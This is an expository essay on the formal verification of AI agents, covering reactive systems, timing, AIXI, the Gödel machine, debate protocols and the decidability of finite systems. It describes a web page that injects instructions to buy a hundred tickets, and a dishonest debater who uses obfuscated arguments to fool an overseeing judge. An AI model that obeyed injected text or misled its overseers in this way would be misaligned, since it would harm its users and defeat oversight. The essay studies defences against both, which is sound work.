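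Cockshott and Michaelson concede that input removes a limit on the complexity of what a computer can store or output. A computer that starts with a blank disk and a program of 2¹⁹ bits (64 kilobytes), and receives no other input, can never store or output anything whose Kolmogorov complexity is much more than 2¹⁹ bits. Because an agent receives input, its behaviour after a month of use may depend on a great deal of information that was in neither its code nor its weights when someone verified it.

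### An agent as a reactive system

A reactive system is one that keeps responding to its surroundings. It has a set of states S, a set of possible inputs I, a set of possible outputs O, a starting state s₀, and a step function

f : S × I → S × O,

which takes the current state and an input and gives a new state and an output. The tank's controller is a small example. The input is the gauge reading, the output is the order to the valve, and the state is the valve's setting for the coming second.

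A language-model agent with tools fits the same definition. The state contains the conversation so far and any notes or files the agent keeps. The weights and the surrounding code don't change during the run, so they belong to f. Suppose a user asks for a train to Leeds that arrives before noon. This request is the first input, and the agent's first output is a query to a timetable website. The page the website returns is the second input, and the agent might then output an order for a ticket. If the model picks its words partly at random, the random numbers can count as part of the input.

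The second input depends on the first output, because the website responds to the agent's query. One can model the surroundings as another reactive system, whose inputs are the agent's outputs. The world model of Dalrymple and colleagues represents the surroundings in this way, and their policy takes in the whole history of observations and actions. Wegner's complaint therefore doesn't apply to their scheme, though it does apply to proofs about single outputs, such as Katz and colleagues' proofs for the ACAS Xu networks.

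A verifier could instead allow every possible input at every step, which removes the need for a model of the website. But the proof may then fail for any agent capable of doing damage, because one possible web page contains instructions from a stranger to buy a hundred tickets. A designer could fix this by placing a small program between the agent and the payment system that refuses any order after the first. The proof then needs to cover only that program, whatever the agent reads. (The step function also assumes a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, which an agent able to edit its own code can cross.)

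Some people in AI alignment have a related complaint that recursion theory, the branch of logic that grew out of Turing's work, encouraged people to picture a computer as a fixed program cut off from the world. Recursion theory does allow input, which for a universal machine can be an entire program. But its classical results don't treat input as a huge, messy record of the world or as something to learn from, and they concern algorithms that must always be right. Learning algorithms usually work but can fail on unusual data. A language model's weights are fixed after training, but it also learns new tasks from examples in a conversation, so some of its learning takes place in its state rather than its weights.

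This is a fair criticism of what logicians chose to study, but it does not make their theorems false or irrelevant. The halting argument still applies to an agent that can run arbitrary programs. The criticism mainly shows that a useful specification for a learned system must define which inputs it covers and how often the system may fail. The step function can accommodate both, since it can return a probability for each possible next state and output instead of a single pair.

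### Lee's argument about time

A reactive system's steps are ordered but have no duration. Edward Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that this is a serious omission. According to Lee (2012), in every widely used programming language, whether a program has run correctly does not depend on how long it took, and timing is determined by the implementation rather than specified in the design.

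Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second when its sensor detects a wall 30 metres ahead. Its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop once they are on. Two controllers compute the same function, which takes speed and distance and returns a command. For these inputs, both return the command to brake.

| | First controller | Second controller |
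|---|---|---|
| Order | Brake | Brake |
| Time taken to decide | 0.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Distance covered while deciding | 2 metres | 8 metres |
| Total distance needed to stop | 27 metres | 33 metres |

The first controller stops the vehicle 3 metres from the wall, while the second lets it hit the wall at about 7 metres per second. To stop the vehicle in time, a controller must give the order in under 0.25 seconds. A proof that both controllers compute the right function doesn't show that they meet this deadline. The two controllers could run the same code, one on a fast chip and the other on a slow one.

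Engineers can try to calculate the longest time that a program will take. Lee, in *Absolutely Positively on Time*, explains why this is hard on a modern processor, which keeps some data in fast memory and some in slow, and starts on instructions before it knows whether it will need them. Even a successful calculation is fragile. As Lee's slides for *Time for High Confidence Software Systems* point out, the result holds only for that exact hardware and software. (How long an operation takes can also leak secrets, as with the password checker.)

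Lee's remedy is to change the computers. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a project called PRET, which gives software access to the precise timing that digital circuits already have, and another, Ptides, which does something similar for programs spread over several machines. Both projects again follow the strategy of building for verification, this time for duration. Lee and Lohstroh (2021), in *Time for All Programs, Not Just Real-Time Programs*, argue that time is useful in ordinary software as well. For example, if an agent tells a bank to make a payment and a supervisor on another computer tells it to cancel the payment, timestamps can help the bank process the two instructions in the order they were sent.

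Lee's argument seems right for brakes, where a late answer counts as wrong. His remedy is harder to apply to a large language model on a remote server, because its response time may vary with the length of its answer and the number of other users. A designer can still avoid relying on the model's speed by adding a simple timer to the vehicle that applies the brakes whenever no order arrives within 0.2 seconds. In that case, the vehicle travels 4 metres before braking and stops after a total of 29 metres. It will sometimes brake unnecessarily, but meeting the deadline now depends on the timer instead of a network.

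### Timed automata

Proving that a system meets a deadline requires a model that includes time. The standard choice is the timed automaton, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of clocks, which start at 0 and all advance at the same rate. Each transition between states has a condition, called a guard, that compares clocks with whole numbers. It also has a list of clocks that it resets to 0. A state can have a time limit, a clock value that the automaton may not exceed while it stays in that state. A run alternates between waiting, which adds the same amount to every clock, and making a transition whose guard is true.

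The automaton for the braking controller has three states and one clock x, measured in milliseconds. It starts in the state "watching". When an obstacle appears, it resets x and enters "deciding", and when the controller gives its order, it enters "braking". The specification is that the automaton is never in "deciding" with x ≥ 250. For the first controller, "deciding" has the time limit x ≤ 100, so the specification holds. For the second, the limit is x ≤ 400, so the automaton can stay in "deciding" until x reaches 250, which violates the specification.

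A plain Turing machine description can't express how long its own runs take in milliseconds. It can state that a controller gives its order within a thousand steps, but converting those steps to milliseconds requires a claim about the hardware. A Turing machine can still calculate with times written on its tape as data, as the programs that verify timed automata do.

Adding a deadline also changes the logical form of the requirement. "The controller eventually brakes" is a liveness property, which no finite log can refute, and both controllers have it. "The controller brakes within 250 milliseconds" is a safety property, since a log that shows 250 milliseconds without braking refutes it. Many requirements that people phrase with "eventually" are about deadlines, and stating the deadline makes violations detectable.

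### What the richer models cost

Each addition to the model affects what a verifier can decide, and also creates new claims about the real system for someone to check.

| Model | Can one procedure always decide whether a forbidden state is reachable? | Extra claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive system with unlimited memory | No | The model includes every input channel, and steps don't overlap |
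| Reactive system with finitely many states and inputs | Yes, in principle | The same, and that the states are all there are |
| Timed automaton | Yes, in principle | The same, and every time limit |
| Timed automaton whose clocks can pause | No | The same, and when each clock pauses |

Interaction does not make safety properties harder to decide. A reactive system is unsafe if some finite sequence of messages leads to a violation, and one can search through these sequences just as Kang and Kim search through single inputs. Being unsafe is therefore still a Σ₁ statement, and being safe is still Π₁. Liveness can become much harder to decide, because the requirement has to hold for every infinite sequence of messages, and those can't be listed.

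A clock can take infinitely many values, but Alur and Dill showed that a verifier can group them into finitely many regions. In the second braking controller, every number in the model is a multiple of 50 milliseconds, so the clock can count in units of 50 milliseconds, which makes the largest number 8. No guard or time limit can distinguish 3.2 from 3.7, so the verifier needs to consider only the nine whole values from 0 to 8, the eight gaps between them and everything above 8, which makes 18 regions. With several clocks, it must also track which will reach a whole number first, and the number of regions grows exponentially as clocks are added.

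Reachability for timed automata becomes undecidable in general if clocks can pause. Engineers often want such clocks, for instance to measure how long a program has worked on a task when other programs keep interrupting it. Even without pausing clocks, it is undecidable in general whether one timed automaton can do everything another can, which an engineer might want to know when comparing a detailed model with a simpler one. A timed automaton also has only finitely many states apart from its clocks, so it can't represent an agent's notes if they may grow without limit. It suits smaller parts of the system, such as a rule that the agent must wait ten minutes after announcing a payment so that a supervisor can cancel it.

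The extra claims can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose two people share a bank account containing £100, and each asks a different cash machine for £80 at the same moment. In a step-function model, the first withdrawal leaves £20 and the bank refuses the second. But if both machines read the balance before either changes it, both will pay out, for a total of £160. The model's proof that nobody can overdraw the account is still valid, but it assumes that each withdrawal is a single step, and the bank's software has to make that true. When an AI agent calls several tools at once, the same problem can arise with any file or account the tools share.

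Time limits need the same scrutiny. The proof for the first braking controller depends on the figure of 100 milliseconds, which has to come from measurement or an analysis of the chip. An engineer who later installs a larger network or moves the same one to a different processor has to establish that figure again, even if every output stays the same.

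## The view that idealised machines guide research and do not certify systems

Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically. Its models assume even more than Turing's endless tape. One is an agent that considers every possible program before it acts, and another relies on debaters with unlimited computing power. Researchers in the field use theorems about these machines to find out which problems more computing power would and wouldn't solve. Few of them claim that such a theorem certifies a real system.

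### Reasoning about systems that do not exist yet

In 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi defended this kind of work by comparing it to looking for a cure for a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Nobody can test a drug on such a disease, and nobody could then experiment on AI systems far more capable than the ones that existed. Researchers can now experiment on much stronger systems, but still not on future ones. Shimi suggested borrowing from theoretical computer science, where people have had to invent unusual ways of learning about problems they can't solve.

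One of these is the reduction, which shows that a task is impossible because an easier one is. Proofs from the halting problem use this method. Shimi applied it to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. He argued that if it is hard to give an AI a good stand-in for a fixed set of human values, it should be at least as hard for values that keep changing. He conceded that people dispute whether changing values are harder to capture, but thought this was the right thing to argue about.

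Researchers can learn from an unrealistic model by using reductions. Unlimited computing power usually makes an agent's task easier, so if an agent fails even with it, a real agent of the same design will probably fail too. Success with unlimited power is much weaker evidence that a real agent will succeed. Unlike minimal models, which omit only details that make no difference, these models omit limits that matter enormously, so researchers have to check whether each theorem still holds with those limits restored.

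### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a formal definition of a perfectly intelligent agent. At each step k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the world returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. AIXI treats the world as an unknown program q running on a universal Turing machine U, and chooses

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The round brackets after argmax, max and Σ show what each ranges over. The last step that matters to the agent is m, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The final sum covers every program that would turn the actions a₁…aₘ into exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. In words, AIXI considers every program that fits its experience so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the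 best action at every later step.

Suppose that one step remains and only two programs fit the past. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 13 bits long, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 5. The first program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second, so the expected reward is 8/9 for the left lever and 5/9 for the right, and AIXI pulls the left one. If the right lever gave 10 in the second program, its expected reward would be 10/9 and AIXI would pull it instead.

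No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is therefore the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that uses the same average. This is close to true by definition. A more substantial result concerns Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI extends. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states that the number of wrong predictions it makes about any deterministic computable sequence of bits is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. *2006* (2007), a retrospective on 75 years of AI, adds a result about action. Suppose some agent can learn, in every environment of a given class, to do as well on average as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Then an agent that weighs the environments as AIXI does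 can too.

The class of all computable environments doesn't meet that condition. It includes environments where the agent's first move permanently determines whether it receives constant reward or none, so no agent can recover from a mistake. According to *Bad Universal Priors*, AIXI also explores too little, so it may never lose its initial bias.

That bias comes from the choice of U. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how much this choice matters, even though any universal machine can simulate any other. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and only the first m steps count. One can build a universal machine that reads the first m bits of a program as a key, flips the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1, and runs the rest of the program on the result. All keys are the same length, so they have equal weight. AIXI then expects any actions it takes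 to have the same effect as coin tosses, so it rates every policy equally. With another choice of U, AIXI will follow almost any fixed routine for as long as the routine brings in some reward.

These failures remain when the idealisation is relaxed, because AIXI already has unlimited computing power. They suggest that designers can't rely on raw capability to correct a bad starting assumption. The optimality result doesn't carry over in the same way, because AIXI is not computable. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps, but it still needs about t × 2^l steps to choose an action, or about t × 10³⁰ when l = 100. Schmidhuber and others treat AIXI as a yardstick for practical systems, which seems a fair description of its use.

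### Agents made of the same material as their world

AIXI also assumes a boundary between agent and world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees a screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. Nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that a real agent is "embedded", or made of the same material as its world. A robot's computer is a physical object that the robot can damage, copy or improve. Because the robot is smaller than the world, it can't hold an exact model of it. Parts of the robot may also end up working against the whole.

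Embedded agents can have trouble even with an easy choice. Suppose an agent knows its own program and must take either £5 or £10. It decides by looking for proofs about what would happen if it took each. It might find a proof that taking the £5 yields 5 and taking the £10 yields 0, and so take the £5. Because it doesn't take the £10, the claim about the £10 is true in logic, where an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Logicians can show that such proofs exist for some simple agents, and more computing power only helps the agent find them. AIXI avoids the problem because it treats its actions as coming from outside the world it models.

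Wyeth and Hutter tested the most obvious way to embed AIXI, which is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. They call this version joint AIXI. Their test world returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this simple rule. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Joint AIXI does learn every deterministic computable world if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

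A related difficulty arises when a world contains a second agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the standard model can't capture a game against an opponent who may be running a similar policy. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so none of those worlds contains another AIXI. A similar problem arises with finite computation. An agent that runs through every hypothesis up to some size does more work than any one of those hypotheses, so it is too big to be among them.

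Wyeth and Hutter favour a repair based on reflective oracles. Such an oracle answers questions about machines that may consult it, and answers at random where a fixed answer would create a paradox. AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. It still needs unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own program.

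Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she published in 2021, departs much further from AIXI. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action whose worst result over the set is best. A hypothesis can therefore say that it rains on every even-numbered day and leave the odd days entirely open, which suits an agent too small to model everything. (The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues use sets of distributions for a similar reason.)

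The physicalist part removes the boundary. A hypothesis describes the universe without marking any part of it as the agent, and it relates physical events to the results of computations. The agent uses this to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a calculator is computing 7 × 8 if its display would have been different had the product been different. A stone would have been the same either way, so it is not computing the product. The agent's own program is one more that the universe may or may not run, and the agent's goals concern which programs run and what results they give.

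Awkwardly, such an agent can never count an additional computation as making things worse. It could not prefer, for example, that a simulation of someone's suffering had never run. So far the theory consists mainly of definitions and supporting theorems, and nobody can use it to build a practical agent. It addresses the boundary AIXI assumes between agent and environment more directly than the amount of computation AIXI requires.

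### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, is computable and contains a description of its own hardware. It runs a solver, which works on a task, alongside a searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the goal and whatever the designer knows about the environment. It looks for a replacement program p and a proof that

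expected utility of switching to p now > expected utility of carrying on.

When it finds both, the machine switches to p, which can replace any part of the software, including the searcher. The alternative, carrying on, includes the option of searching longer for something better than p. If the axioms are true, the machine therefore can't do better in expectation by waiting, so Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal.

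Suppose the machine has to sort 10,000 lists as quickly as possible, and its current method takes a million cycles per list. The searcher finds a method that takes 20,000 cycles per list but needs 100 million cycles to install. The old method would take 10 billion cycles in total, and the new one would take 300 million, including installation. The new program can also keep the searcher, so the machine loses nothing by switching early.

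These figures depend on an axiom about how long each instruction takes. Lee explains that on a modern chip this time varies with which data are in fast memory. If the new method uses memory badly, the machine may follow a valid proof and still replace a good program with a slower one. A designer could add delays and failure rates to the axioms, but those would also be assumptions about the hardware. The Gödel machine therefore assumes the adequacy claim and cannot prove it.

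Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a different problem in 2013, one that better hardware would not solve. Suppose the replacement program p contains a new proof searcher that uses the same axioms. To justify relying on all of the new searcher's proofs, the old searcher would need to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent theory can prove "if this theory proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. The machine can still accept a particular change that it has checked, but it can't use this reasoning to accept every change its successor might make. A system whose changes must all pass a fixed outside checker avoids the difficulty, because the system never has to prove that the checker is sound.

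Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem doesn't depend on unlimited computation, but it sets no limit on how long the searcher will take to find a proof, and useful proofs about complicated software may take far too long. In 2025 researchers built a "Darwin Gödel Machine" that rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that do well on programming tests. It improves itself, but the theorem doesn't apply because the machine doesn't prove that its changes are useful.

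### Debate with unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. The proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving et al. treat as an empirical question.

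To find out how much a weak judge could learn from a debate between AIs, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a fixed power of the length of the question q. If one AI, Alice, supplies a statement x, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x) by checking x. If a second AI, Bob, may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x∀y H(q, x, y), because Alice needs a statement that no reply can defeat. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of q, the debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

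Irving and colleagues take this from a textbook theorem, but a halving argument explains why it holds. Take a machine whose whole state fits into 100 bits. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so if it ever stops, it stops within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. Alice claims that after this many steps it will have stopped with the answer "yes", and Bob disagrees. Alice must then state what the memory will contain halfway through, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They split the chosen half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge checks against the machine's rule table. If Alice's original claim is true, she wins by always giving the true contents of the memory. If it is false, her account of at least one half is false in each round, and Bob wins by always choosing a false half. The judge has to read only about 10,000 bits.

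In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which the judge reads less. The computation is laid out as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate and three bits of Alice's list, which give the gate's output and its two inputs.

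Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak judge of any truth in PSPACE, without a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that the classical proofs need the computation in an exact mathematical form, such as a Turing machine. Human judgement isn't available in that form, because we can record a person's answers to questions but don't have the program that produces them. The halving debate still works with human judgement, because the judge can settle the last step by asking someone.

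Irving and colleagues warned that their complexity results were "analogies only". In the halving example, Bob has to know what the memory will contain after 2⁹⁹ steps, which no real computer could work out by running the machine. In their one experiment, which was on a much smaller scale, two agents argued about which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

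### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. The same problem recurs each time the range is split further, and any single statement the judge checks will almost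 certainly be true. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, since a proof that the number is composite looks very different. In the physics debates, however, they could find no reliable difference between obfuscated arguments and honest ones.

The PSPACE theorem therefore doesn't hold when the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can then trust roughly the conclusions in the class MA, for which a fast judge with random numbers can check a written proof. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. Shimi's rule fits this case well, since the theorem about unlimited debaters guaranteed little about real ones, and investigating why it failed produced a well-defined problem.

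### Protocols for limited debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution. Its honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however long the computation is. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

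*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He gives each part a probability of being true, and Alice picks one and says whether his figure is too high or too low. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 20 parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one. Bob gives each part a probability of 95 per cent. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only 5 percentage points and she earns very little. The paper proves that Bob can always produce good enough probabilities with computing power comparable to Alice's, provided each claim has only a small number of parts.

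An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't change the conclusion much. The protocol therefore rejects some correct but unstable arguments. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions. According to the July 2026 revision, the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error.

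The same three worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In the version by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, in which case she loses, or picks a part at random to examine next. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support her claim:

| Papers that Alice says support her | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
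|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | about 26 per cent |
| 50 | 1 | 2 per cent |

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, and Bob's chance of picking a false part is at least 1/ρ. For a two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. If each paper's claim rests on 99 more papers, and so on for five levels, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. One run of the debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of catching a lie, so about 4,700 runs give a 99 per cent chance of catching it.

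Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question here, and Bob never has to work out which parts are false. This theorem assumes much less about the debaters than the original, but it covers fewer arguments. If a conclusion needs all its parts to be true, as in an ordinary mathematical proof, ρ equals the number of parts. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 has only two parts at each level, but it takes about 1,024 rounds of halving to reach a single possible factor. The theorem then guarantees only a 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of catching the lie, so the method needs arguments that are shallow as well as robust.

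Even within these limits, the theorem doesn't certify a trained system, because it assumes that the person judging the final claim is right and that training has produced debaters who play well. Irving and colleagues also intended debate mainly for training, and expected that a deployed system could give its answer without a debate.

Li and colleagues also prove that if even the best way of splitting up a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that can only ask a human judge questions needs at least on the order of ρ^d questions. A protocol that needs fewer must use some knowledge of how human judgement works. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of a human judge, as the classical single-prover proofs would require. Chen and colleagues have made a start with sources of answers that have a simple algebraic structure, where their judge needs to ask the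 source only one question. They see this as a first step towards sources that a simple learned model could imitate.

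## Whether the finiteness of real systems makes them checkable

AIXI, the unlimited debaters and Turing's machines all have more memory than any real computer could have. Because real computers are finite, a verifier could in principle check every case, and some people conclude that undecidability is irrelevant to the AI systems that run on them. In practice, this helps only if there are few enough cases to check individually or the verifier can check many at once.

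### Counting the cases

Safety is decidable for every finite machine, because a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If the machine takes no input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and then repeat itself for ever, so a verifier can watch it for 2ⁿ steps and stop. If the machine does take input, the verifier can list the initial state, add every state that some input leads to, and do the same for each added state until no new ones appear. The machine is safe if no state on the list violates the specification.

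For a small system this is a practical method. A network with two 8-bit inputs has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a verifier can test a million prompts a second, the times are as follows:

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time to test them all |
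|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | about 3 hours |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | about 32 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |
| 1,000 tokens | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10⁴⁹⁸⁶ years |

Faster computers hardly change this, since each extra token multiplies the work by 100,000.

However, these figures measure only the work needed to check every case. A program that ignores its prompt and always replies "no" also has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, but anyone can verify it by reading one line of code. The number of cases therefore sets an upper limit on the work needed to check a system, and the actual work may be far less.

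### Systems that must halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) want developers to use only designs certain to halt. They assume that someone has written a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, a verifier can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result.

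They know that this is usually impractical, and they suggest a more practical alternative. The system runs the judge on each output as it is produced, and if the judge rejects the output, the system returns a dummy output that the judge accepts. No one then has to check the network itself. This design is sound whenever someone can write the judge, as with the small program that blocks an agent's second ticket order. Writing the judge is easy for a rule such as "the confidence score must lie between 0 and 1", one of their examples. For a chatbot, the judge would have to recognise harmful advice, and nobody knows how to write that function.

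Loops complicate the scheme. A language model writes one token at a time and might never produce the token that ends its reply, so developers cap the reply's length. An agent program then calls the model repeatedly, which creates a second loop with no cap. Melo and colleagues would add a counter, or something equivalent, that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Guaranteed halting does not by itself make alignment and other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues claim that it does. For example, a program could receive a number n, test whether the even number 2n + 4 is the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden act if it is not. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Another program could perform the forbidden act if Turing machine e halts within n steps. It also halts on every input,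 and it is safe on all inputs exactly when e never halts, so no verifier can correctly classify every program of this kind. The properties of the networks that Melo and colleagues describe are decidable because the networks' inputs have a fixed length. Halting is not necessary either, since the tank's controller runs forever and has a short safety proof.

They also set a target for practical use: the number of possible states should be nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2 to the power of a million, with about 32 final states for human experts to examine. A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would get through 2⁸⁰ in about two weeks. But 80 bits can't quite store five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so a language-model agent that met this target could hold less than a sentence in memory.

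### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues with a theorem that the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as computers joined by cables. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

The proof again uses halting. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete halting run, with a finite grid of times and tape squares, the starting tape, the effect of each rule, and a final moment at which M halts. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually confirm, for each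 machine that never halts, that it never halts, and no program can do this.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations, and that finiteness therefore doesn't avoid the earlier impossibility results. The first claim is correct, but it holds only when the size of the configurations has no limit, so the second doesn't follow. He grants that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure. It is also decidable for all structures up to a given size, because there are only finitely many of them. Certifying a controller for every computer with up to 64 gigabytes of memory would take an enormous calculation, but the problem is decidable.

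He removes the limit because a system that rewrites itself might turn into any finite configuration. But a program confined to one data centre can rewrite itself only into programs that fit there. Its code is part of the data centre's memory, so a list of reachable states includes every version the program could become. The certificate no longer covers the system if it acquires more hardware, but a specification could forbid it from doing so. Engineers also routinely prove properties of systems of unlimited size, for instance that a sorting program works on lists of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that settles all such questions, but it doesn't rule out proofs of particular ones.

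His argument about cost is better. He compares verification to chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. In principle one can solve it by working backwards from the final positions, but nobody can do so in practice. He argues that some specifications of self-improving systems are PSPACE-hard to check even in a fixed environment. If so, no polynomial-time method handles them all, unless PSPACE turns out to be no larger than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. (He says that no sub-exponential method exists on this assumption, but the assumption rules out only polynomial ones.)

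### The cost of a time limit

Suppose a program may run for at most T steps and must not perform a forbidden act within that time. This rule is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no checker can always answer sooner by reading the code.

Let D be a checker that claims to be right about every program. One can write a program, d, that does the following:

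1. It runs D on d's own code with the limit T, and does nothing visible meanwhile.
2. If D answers "permitted", d performs the forbidden act.
3. If D answers "forbidden", d does nothing more.

If D answers early enough for d to act before the limit, D is wrong whichever answer it gives. A checker that is always right must therefore use at least a constant fraction of the budget on d, where the constant allows for the overhead of running one program inside another. The program d is short because it contains only a fixed amount of code and the number T. A limit of a trillion steps can be written in 40 bits. When Pérez-Acle tried several checkers against their own versions of d, only the one that used the whole budget was right at every limit he tested.

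This gives a lower bound for finite machines too. If a program with m bits of state has done nothing forbidden in 2^m steps, it never will, so checking its first 2^m steps is the same as checking it forever. Therefore, some program with about m bits of code forces any always-correct checker to take on the order of 2^m steps, which is about 10³⁰ for m = 100. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of state must use more than about m bits.

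Melo and colleagues argued informally that verifying any computer requires a much bigger one, that verifying the bigger one requires a bigger one still, and so on without end. Pérez-Acle's proof supports the first step, at least for a checker that must handle every program of a given size. But the series needn't continue, because to trust the checker, people need a proof about that one program, not a second checker that can handle every program as large as the first.

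The theorem means that an always-correct inspection of code written by an AI agent can't be reliably faster than running the code in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden act if the code attempts it. A faster inspection will give no verdict or a wrong one on some programs. Giving no verdict is often acceptable, and many programs, such as the water tank's controller, can be checked quickly however long they run.

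### Which machine a transformer is

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position take in information from other positions, or only from earlier ones in models that write text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what such a network can compute, which depends on whether it may write intermediate steps and how precise its numbers are.

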